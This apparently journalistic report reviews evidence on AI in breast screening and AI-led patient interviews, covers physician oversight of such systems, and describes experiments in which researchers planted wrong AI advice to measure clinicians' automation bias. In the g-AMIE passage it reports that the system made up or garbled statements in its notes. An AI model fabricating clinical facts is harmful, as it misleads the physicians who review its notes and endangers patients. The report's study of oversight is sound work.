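PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, is larger but observational. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan. Software from the company Vara, which employed some of the study's authors, tagged 57% of scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It selected another 1.5% for a warning, which appeared only if a radiologist judged the scan unsuspicious. The radiologist then saw the suspicious area and could accept or reject the warning. This order gave radiologists a chance to form their own opinion before seeing a warning, although the "normal" tag was visible from the start.

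After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). The warnings led radiologists to find 204 cancers in scans they would otherwise have cleared.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans tagged "normal" and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom feature that helps with difficult images. The comparison group therefore contained more suspicious scans. Radiologists and sites also differed in how much they used the software. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis plan and tested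 the replacement with simulations and a placebo comparison. Those checks are reassuring, but the finding that recalls didn't rise still depends on the statistical model. The higher detection rate is more convincing because it also appeared in MASAI, a randomized trial.

### A low score means less attention

When the software gives a low score to a scan that contains a cancer, one radiologist reads it instead of two. Suppose each radiologist has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain faint tumor. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook it only 9% of the time, so removing the second reading would raise the risk of a miss from 9% to 30%. In practice the increase is smaller, because two radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers. It is greatest for tumors that a second radiologist would have spotted and the software did not.

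PRAIM suggests that a low score can reduce attention even when two radiologists still read each scan. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged "normal", 30 seconds for untagged scans and 99 seconds for those with a warning. Part of this gap is natural, because normal scans are easier to read. But among scans that the software classed as normal, radiologists also found cancer less often in the AI group (20 in 154,891 scans, or about 13 per 100,000) than in the comparison group (25 in 107,164, or about 23 per 100,000). They may have looked less carefully at scans tagged "normal". With so few cancers and no random assignment, chance or the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference. Eisemann and colleagues write that the tag may "exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls. The same bias could lead a radiologist to dismiss a real tumor, a risk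 that other researchers have tested with deliberately wrong AI suggestions.

In MASAI, one radiologist reads each low-scoring scan and can recall the woman for further tests. The radiologist can therefore still catch cancers the software missed, unlike the nurse who answers sepsis alerts.

Software can also add a check without replacing a radiologist. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, using AI after routine double reading found more cancers but raised the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The researchers also modeled a workflow in which AI replaced the second reader for some scans. It would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that double reading had caught. Savings depend on how the software is used in the reading process. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*,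 Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn that replacing one reader outright may simply move work to the meetings that settle disagreements.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI by testing a strategy in which no human read low-risk scans. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarizes the results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The trial included 31,301 women, just under half of whom had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles. In the AI strategy, software classed scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers applied both this strategy and standard double reading to every woman's scan.

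| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings. Recalls rose by about 15%, well beyond the researchers' 5% margin, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. The extra recalls occurred mainly with ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, both recalls and detection stayed about the same.

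The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed, for a net gain of 30. Of those 24, the software had scored 11 as low-risk, so under the new rule no radiologist would have seen them. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, and most were subtle. The other 13 had high enough scores to reach two radiologists, who did not recall the women even with AI support. A program that adopted the strategy would find more cancers overall, but it would give a clear result to some women whose cancers double reading would have caught.

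Those women were still diagnosed in the trial because everyone also had standard double reading. This made the trial ethically easier to run, but it meant the researchers could not compare interval cancers under the two strategies. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers called for more research on the legal and safety questions of leaving low-risk scans unread.

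Reanalyses of scans that radiologists had already read also support this approach. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. Sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist would have cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal" in PRAIM, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls 15% lower.

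In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged "normal" and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven across the whole AI group. This is a serious argument for leaving the lowest-risk scans unread, since a recall causes anxiety and uses up appointments. But radiologists read every scan in all three analyses, so none of them measures how women fare when no radiologist reads their scans. A missed breast cancer also needs to be caught sooner than early eye disease. The next scan is two years away in Córdoba and three in the UK, and some tumors spread before then.

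On November 23, 2026, researchers in England launched EDITH, a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang reports that at least one radiologist will read every scan, and that the National Health Service will change its current procedure only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

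### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and doctors call the detection of these cancers overdiagnosis. A woman who has one removed goes through surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, without benefit. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may or may not become invasive cancer.

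In PRAIM, DCIS accounted for more than half of the increase. Radiologists found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with AI support and 0.8 without it, while invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer of the most aggressive invasive cancers. In AITIC, carcinomas in situ rose by 35% and invasive cancers by 10%. The MASAI results are more encouraging. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel notes that most of the extra cancers in that trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but a small invasive cancer can also be slow-growing, so its type alone doesn't show whether finding it helped the patient.

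The number of interval cancers is more informative. In MASAI, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later as interval cancers. The other 1.2 are a mixture of cancers that the next screening round would have found and cancers that would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cases were early discoveries if the AI group has correspondingly fewer cancers in later rounds, but many were overdiagnosed if its total stays higher.

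The trial's sensitivity figures should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason. Gommers and colleagues report 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, but finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. Even if the interval cancer rate had not fallen, finding 6.4 cancers instead of 5.0 would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

### Who decides when to drop a reader?

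MASAI and AITIC used the same version of Transpara, but the same score led to different treatment.

| Score | Readers in MASAI | Readers under the AITIC strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |

Researchers chose these cut-offs, but in an ordinary program the people who run it should choose them, because they must weigh missed cancers against radiologists' time and needless recalls. Eisemann and colleagues describe cut-offs calibrated on older German scans to tag about 60% as normal. That percentage can help the people running a program estimate how much reading they might avoid, but not decide how many missed cancers to accept.

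A manufacturer's software update can also change which scans get a second reader, even if the cut-off stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara on Norwegian scans. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would reduce the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads from about 13% to 6.5%. This update helped, but a program would need to test each new version to know whether it does. The cut-off may also need adjusting to local conditions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, the scores differed from those on older scans and the cut-off needed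 recalibration.

Both versions of Transpara gave a score below 10 to about 55% of interval cancers, so most of these women's scans would have had one reader under MASAI's rule. A second reader could not have caught all of these cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%), even though they were looking for something earlier readers might have missed.

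The radiologist who reads a low-scoring scan is responsible for her own reading, but she can't tell from one case whether a colleague would have seen more. The screening program has to look for missed cancers across many cases, and random checks work less well here than in eye screening. In PRAIM and AITIC, radiologists found 0.1 to 0.6 cancers per 1,000 scans that the software classed as low-risk, so a second reading of 10,000 such scans might turn up only one to six. A program can learn more by looking up the original score of every woman who later develops an interval cancer and having radiologists re-examine her scan, though it may have to wait two or three years for enough cases.

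## AI that interviews patients while a physician decides on care

A physician who approves a treatment plan after an AI interview hasn't met the patient, and she depends on the questions the software asked and the notes it wrote. She has less information than a radiologist reading a low-scoring mammogram, who looks at the same image as the software.

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) uses a large language model to interview patients by text, list possible diagnoses and propose care. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., July 2025) introduced a restricted version, guardrailed-AMIE (g-AMIE). It interviews the patient but withholds individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that person. It then drafts both for a primary care physician, who can edit the drafts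 and must approve them before the patient sees them. g-AMIE is restricted this way because regulations generally reserve such advice for licensed professionals, who are accountable for it.

g-AMIE's advice is at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale of authority because it has no effect until a physician confirms it. The interview runs without live supervision, so the physician can review it whenever she has time.

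### From interview to draft plan

g-AMIE consists of three programs, or agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The first conducts the interview. Suppose a woman writes that she has had pain in her upper right abdomen since yesterday. The agent starts with broad questions about the pain, her past illnesses, her medicines and her family. Once it has enough for a differential diagnosis, meaning a ranked list of possible conditions, it asks narrower questions to tell them apart, such as whether the pain gets worse after fatty meals. Finally it summarizes what she has written, asks her to correct any mistakes, and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.

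The second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. Telling the first agent not to give such advice would not be enough, because worried patients press for answers and a model trained to be helpful may give them. In one test, a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, and g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

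The third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. It writes the first two parts, uses them to write the assessment and plan, and then drafts a message to the patient. An early omission can therefore distort everything after it. In one consultation, g-AMIE left out the patient's upper right abdominal pain and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

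The physician reviews all this in a "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She could notice that the abdominal pain is missing from the note by comparing it with the transcript, but that comparison can't supply the answer to a question that g-AMIE never asked.

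### The simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a type of examination that medical schools use, in which actors play patients. The actors performed each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision. All the clinicians worked by text, under the same ban on advice, and wrote the same kind of note and message. More experienced physicians then reviewed each case in the cockpit without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

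| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Questions about warning signs covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Expected steps included in the plan | 39% | 34% | 33% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Favorable overall rating after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

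Gemini graded the diagnoses and plans against an answer key, but the physicians' ratings also favored g-AMIE. Although g-AMIE usually named the right condition, its plans included less than 40% of the steps that the scenario's writers expected. All three groups often failed to send patients to more urgent care when the scenario required it.

The comparison is a poor measure of clinicians' ordinary skill. They normally talk to patients and examine them, and nobody had trained them to interview by text while withholding their conclusions. Vedadi and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Google, acknowledge that they designed the workflow around AI and that the study probably underestimates the clinicians' skill.

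The reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit half of g-AMIE's plans. The most important finding for oversight is that, according to the independent raters, their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. Part of this difference is expected, because a good draft has more room to get worse than a poor one. The raters and reviewers may also have disagreed about what a good note looks like.

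The reviewers' edits still tended to improve follow-up arrangements, and often added urgent referrals or important tests. The reviewers also consistently corrected statements that g-AMIE had made up or garbled. Such statements occurred about as often as memory errors in the clinicians' notes (12.5%, compared with 14% to 21%). The study therefore supports physician review as a way to catch factual errors and missing safety steps, but not as a reliable way to improve the diagnosis.

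Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. The two figures come from separate experiments, and the difference might be smaller for spoken consultations, which are usually faster than typed ones. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, the reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding. They also wanted options beyond the two they had, such as calling the patient, ordering a test or sending an ambulance.

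### What counts as individual advice?

Only one rater judged each interview, which makes the figures for breaches less certain. Raters found that g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice in none of its interviews, compared with 15% of the physicians' interviews and 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The remaining cases were doubtful.

Raters also disagreed during the system's development, when three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. The checking agent's prompt later matched the answer key about 96% of the time, but that key used labels from only the two students who agreed with each other most, so it left out some of the hardest disagreements.

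Raters disagree because the definition depends on whether a statement is tailored to the patient, and almost everything a clinician says in a consultation is tailored to some extent. In one scenario, g-AMIE told a patient who had just reported a blood pressure reading that a more detailed log would be helpful. This could be a request for information or a recommendation to monitor blood pressure at home. In another, a patient didn't understand the term "complete mole" in her laboratory report. The nurse practitioner explained that it is an abnormal pregnancy that cannot produce a living baby and can be linked to cancer. That explained another professional's diagnosis, but the nurse practitioner added that someone should be monitoring the patient's hormone level, which is closer to advice.

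Some cases were clear, such as when one physician, before the reviewing physician had approved anything, told a pregnant patient taking epilepsy drugs that he would order blood work because it was important to adjust her dose. But no definition will remove all the doubtful cases. Even a series of questions about weight loss and relatives with cancer may lead a worried patient to conclude that she has cancer herself.

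### 100 patients in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) reported the first test of AMIE with real patients, at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. This version ran on newer Gemini models and did tell patients about possible diagnoses, in tentative terms, so that they could discuss them with their clinician.

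One hundred adults with urgent care appointments completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their visit. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing. She was to stop a chat if she saw a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

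No supervisor stopped any of the 100 chats, which is reassuring, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors spoke up on three occasions, to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation had yet to happen. No patient turned out to need emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognize an emergency.

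The clinicians received the transcript and a summary before the visit, though in 16 of 60 survey responses they said they had not had a chance to read them. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output used the medical records to determine each patient's final diagnosis. Among the 98 patients who attended their appointment, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the top three in 73 cases and first in 55 (56%).

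These figures may be somewhat too high. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on the judgment of a clinician who could have read AMIE's list first. Some of the agreement could reflect AMIE's influence, much as Epic's first sepsis model got credit for predicting what physicians already suspected. AMIE also did well in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis, so this influence is unlikely to explain most of its success.

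The study then compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians'. AMIE had written its plans for research only, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them. Software put all the plans into the same format and shortened the longer list of diagnoses in each pair. Three physicians then rated each case without knowing which output came from AMIE. Their ratings showed no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the differential diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

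The blinding was only partly successful. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases). With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference in safety does not show that the plans were equally safe.

The clinicians also had much more information. They could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. There is good reason for a system that cannot feel an abdomen or look up last month's blood test to consider more possibilities and order more tests, which makes its plans more expensive. The result therefore does not show that AI is inherently worse at practical planning, though a clinic using this version would need someone to adapt its plans.

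Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group, and the study cannot show whether AMIE led to better diagnoses, shorter visits or healthier patients. Clinicians who had read the material reported in 57% of responses that it had probably or definitely changed what they did, but nobody measured whether the changes helped. Live supervision also took physicians' time, so this was a way to test the system safely rather than a model for saving labor.

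AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on, but it was no more accurate when its confidence was higher. A physician therefore could not use its confidence to decide which cases to check closely, which matters for any later system with less supervision.

### Studies in which AI did better

AI also had the advantage on recommendations in other research. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, April 2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic. The clinic's software, made by K Health, questions patients for about five minutes, reads their medical records, and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

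Expert physicians rated 77% of the software's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the treating physicians' decisions. They rated 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions as potentially harmful. The software and the physician scored equally in 68% of visits, the software scored higher in 21%, and the physician scored higher in 11%.

These were real visits, and the software had the records that AMIE lacked in Boston. But the raters knew which recommendations came from the software, and K Health funded the study and employed people who helped with the ratings. The researchers also chose symptoms on which the software had already proved accurate. In 133 of 639 visits with complete records, the software gave no recommendations because its confidence about whether the patient needed emergency care was too low, and the study left those visits out.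 The result therefore supports using the software on common complaints when its confidence is high.

Following guidelines also raised the score. Prescribing antibiotics for a virus, for example, counted as inadequate, which is fair because the drug would not help. The software was better at following guidelines and spotting warning signs, while physicians were better at adapting to new information during the visit.

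*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested AMIE over several visits. Actors played patients in 100 scenarios, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians. Specialists judged AMIE's management no worse overall than the physicians', and rated its treatments and tests as more precise and its plans as closer to guidelines. The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), describes how AMIE produced the plans. One agent talks to the patient while another searches 627 guideline documents, reads about six of them in full, writes four draft plans and merges them into one with citations.

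A long plan with citations can still omit something urgent. The *Nature* paper's supplement includes a sample plan by AMIE for a patient who may have a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor that can cause dangerously high blood pressure. The supplement notes that the plan left out genetic testing and did not explicitly consider whether the patient's blood pressure was already an emergency.

The scenarios were also based on guidelines, so they favored plans that follow them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), the computational biologist Alfonso Valencia comments that following guidelines closely may not be an advantage in real care, where flexibility often matters as much. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the paper returned to simulation without addressing the Boston finding that physicians' plans were more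 practical. Despite the order of publication, the simulation came first, since the preprint appeared in March 2025, a month before the Boston study began. But Xing's criticism is partly justified, because the supplement's summary of the Boston study mentions the similar ratings for appropriateness and safety but leaves out practicality and cost.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber et al., 2026), a second *Nature* paper, tested MIRA, a system that acts inside a simulated hospital record. MIRA can order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and plan admissions, which would put it at A3 or higher in a real hospital. In simulations based on past patients, its diagnoses were right nearly 88% of the time, compared with 78% for physicians. Xing points out that it ordered about twice as many blood tests, which could explain some of its lead. The lead was also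 smallest for pneumonia and urinary infections, two of the most common reasons for emergency visits.

The evidence is strongest for diagnosis from written records. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1-preview with two experienced physicians on real emergency department cases. Two other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing their source (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67% of the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, compared with 55% of the physicians'. The model and the physicians worked from the same records, so the difference was not due to the model having more information. o1-preview dates from 2024, and current models are considerably stronger.

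The results on management are more mixed. They are good where guidelines largely determine the answer and less clear where a plan has to fit a particular patient's life.

### When one new fact changes the treatment

A drug that suits a disease can still be wrong for a particular patient. For example, the anticoagulant tablets usually given for a lung clot are wrong for a pregnant woman. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) introduces ClinPivot, a test built from such cases. Each question starts with a disease and a suitable drug from a biomedical database, then adds one fact about the patient, such as an allergy, another illness or a second medicine. Often the new fact rules out the original drug, and the model has to choose another from a list.

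The six leading models in the study scored 93% to 96% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, but only 62% to 69% on ClinPivot. OpenAI's o1, the full release of the model in the *Science* study, fell from 96% to 69%. A high exam score did not predict a high ClinPivot score, since DeepSeek R1 came second on the exam and second to last on ClinPivot.

A training experiment suggests that the problem lies partly in applying knowledge. Cho and colleagues trained a small model on the same medical facts in two formats. Training on ordinary questions and answers raised its exam score from 90% to 92% but lowered its ClinPivot score from 62% to 61%. Training on examples that required a treatment decision raised the exam score to 96% and the ClinPivot score to 71%.

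A wrong answer on ClinPivot is not necessarily a dangerous prescription, because the answer key comes from a database that may be incomplete or out of date, and the questions ignore dose, severity and the patient's wishes. ClinPivot compares only models, so it doesn't show whether physicians would do better. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap. Still, the results show why a hospital shouldn't accept exam scores as evidence that a system can choose treatments. The hospital should test whether the system changes its advice when a patient's circumstances change.

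### Must the party who answers also decide?

In October 2026, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians should keep responsibility for management decisions however accurate AI becomes. Rodman knows what AI can do from co-writing the studies of g-AMIE, the Boston clinic and emergency diagnosis.

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) presents Parsons and Rodman's argument, which starts from the difference between naming a disease and deciding what to do about it. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and no formula gives one correct answer. Guidelines reflect trial participants, while many patients have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. "Deviating from the technically correct answer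 is often good medicine," Parsons and Rodman write, and someone has to be accountable for doing so. They believe AI cannot be, because it has nothing to lose. A clinician who will be held accountable for the result weighs the options differently, and one who expects to see the patient again also thinks about how to keep her trust if things go badly.

Someone must answer for the decision, but that alone does not mean a clinician must make it. The maker of the autonomous eye-screening software accepts liability for results that no doctor has checked. A hospital's leaders answer for a sepsis cut-off without meeting the patients it affects. Similarly, a company could insure an AI system that chose treatments, compensate the patients it harmed and correct the software.

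Holding a company to account is harder for a treatment choice than for a diagnosis. An expert can look at a photograph of a retina and see that the software's result was wrong. But if a patient bleeds after starting an anticoagulant, the choice may still have been sensible. Judging it requires knowing why that treatment suited that patient. A clinician who made the choice can explain it and answer questions from a colleague or a court. AMIE's plans cite guidelines, but a citation supports only the general rule and cannot justify departing from it for one patient.

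When reasonable plans differ, this is a good reason to have a clinician decide. It is a weaker reason for an uncomplicated bladder infection, where guidelines largely determine the choice of drug. In such cases, a company could take responsibility for its overall error rate, much as the eye-screening company does.

Parsons and Rodman also suggest that having something at stake improves decisions, but the evidence for this is mixed. A stake can also distort a choice, as when doctors withhold anticoagulants because they would regret causing a bleed. In the virtual urgent care study, the physicians were responsible for their patients, yet raters preferred the software's advice more often than the physicians'. The g-AMIE study cannot settle the question, because its reviewers only acted as if they were responsible and no real patient could be harmed.

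Putting a clinician in charge also does not guarantee that she makes the decision. Parsons and Rodman accept this, writing that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A physician who approves g-AMIE's draft after a quick glance would be answerable for a choice she had not really made. To meet their standard, a clinic would have to give reviewers enough time to think about each plan and a way to contact the patient, which could reduce the 40% saving in physician time.

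In the Boston study, clinicians knew more about their patients than AMIE did, which is a more practical reason to keep them in charge. That advantage could shrink if a later version of AMIE could read medical records, as the urgent care software already does. It might then match clinicians on practicality and cost. Some choices would still depend on how much risk a patient is willing to take, and she would need someone who can discuss that with her and explain the decision afterwards.

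## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers can rarely tell from ordinary practice how often clinicians notice mistakes in the AI output they review, because nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. They therefore plant errors in the advice, or choose cases that the software gets wrong, and count how many clinicians accept the wrong advice.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

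*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted a mistake into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, they intended these to be mistakes that a trained physician could identify.

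Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who saw error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who saw flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

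These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases contained an error. If physicians' scores didn't fall on the other three, they fell by about 28 points on each flawed case. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the others' scores didn't fall at all, the drop among those who consulted it was about 40 points per flawed case.

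The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. Real systems are also wrong less often. In a 2026 trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, the software displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%). Rarer errors harm fewer patients, but each one may be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has just seen 40 correct outputs has little reason to expect a mistake. Not every physician who followed the wrong advice was careless, since someone with no firm opinion has good reason to trust a source that is usually right.

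Written cases may also exaggerate the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, in which researchers checked whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would be similar if physicians had ignored the chatbot or would have written the same thing anyway. It also doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

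### Experienced readers resist more, but not always enough

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had already found a large effect among specialists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them a category for each one, supposedly from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the categories themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

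| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Part of each gap arose because correct suggestions helped readers, so the figures don't measure how much worse readers did than they would have alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the readers were responding to an invented system.

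Experience made more difference in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On some scans, the software had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The study had only nine readers in total, too few to conclude that experts are immune to such AI errors.

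Both studies tested false suggestions that were visible on the screen. Readers may find it harder to notice a cancer when the software has marked nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% when readers worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. With the AI, readers also looked at fewer points per second and spent less time on each. Wrong marks did less harm. On healthy scans that the AI had marked as suspicious, readers were more likely to give the correct all-clear with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). The result for missed cancers is relevant to programs that follow the MASAI trial and give low-scoring scans a single reader.

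### Do explanations help reviewers?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether seeing the reasons for an AI model's answer helps clinicians notice when those reasons are bad. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, and for a biased model the map highlighted irrelevant areas.

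Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The maps contained a clue that the model was unreliable, but most clinicians didn't use it. Heat maps also added little to good predictions in a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review. AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

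Language models can explain their output in words, which are easier to check than a colored patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases, and the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

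| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's diagnosis was correct | Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked and justified | 65% (top of the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

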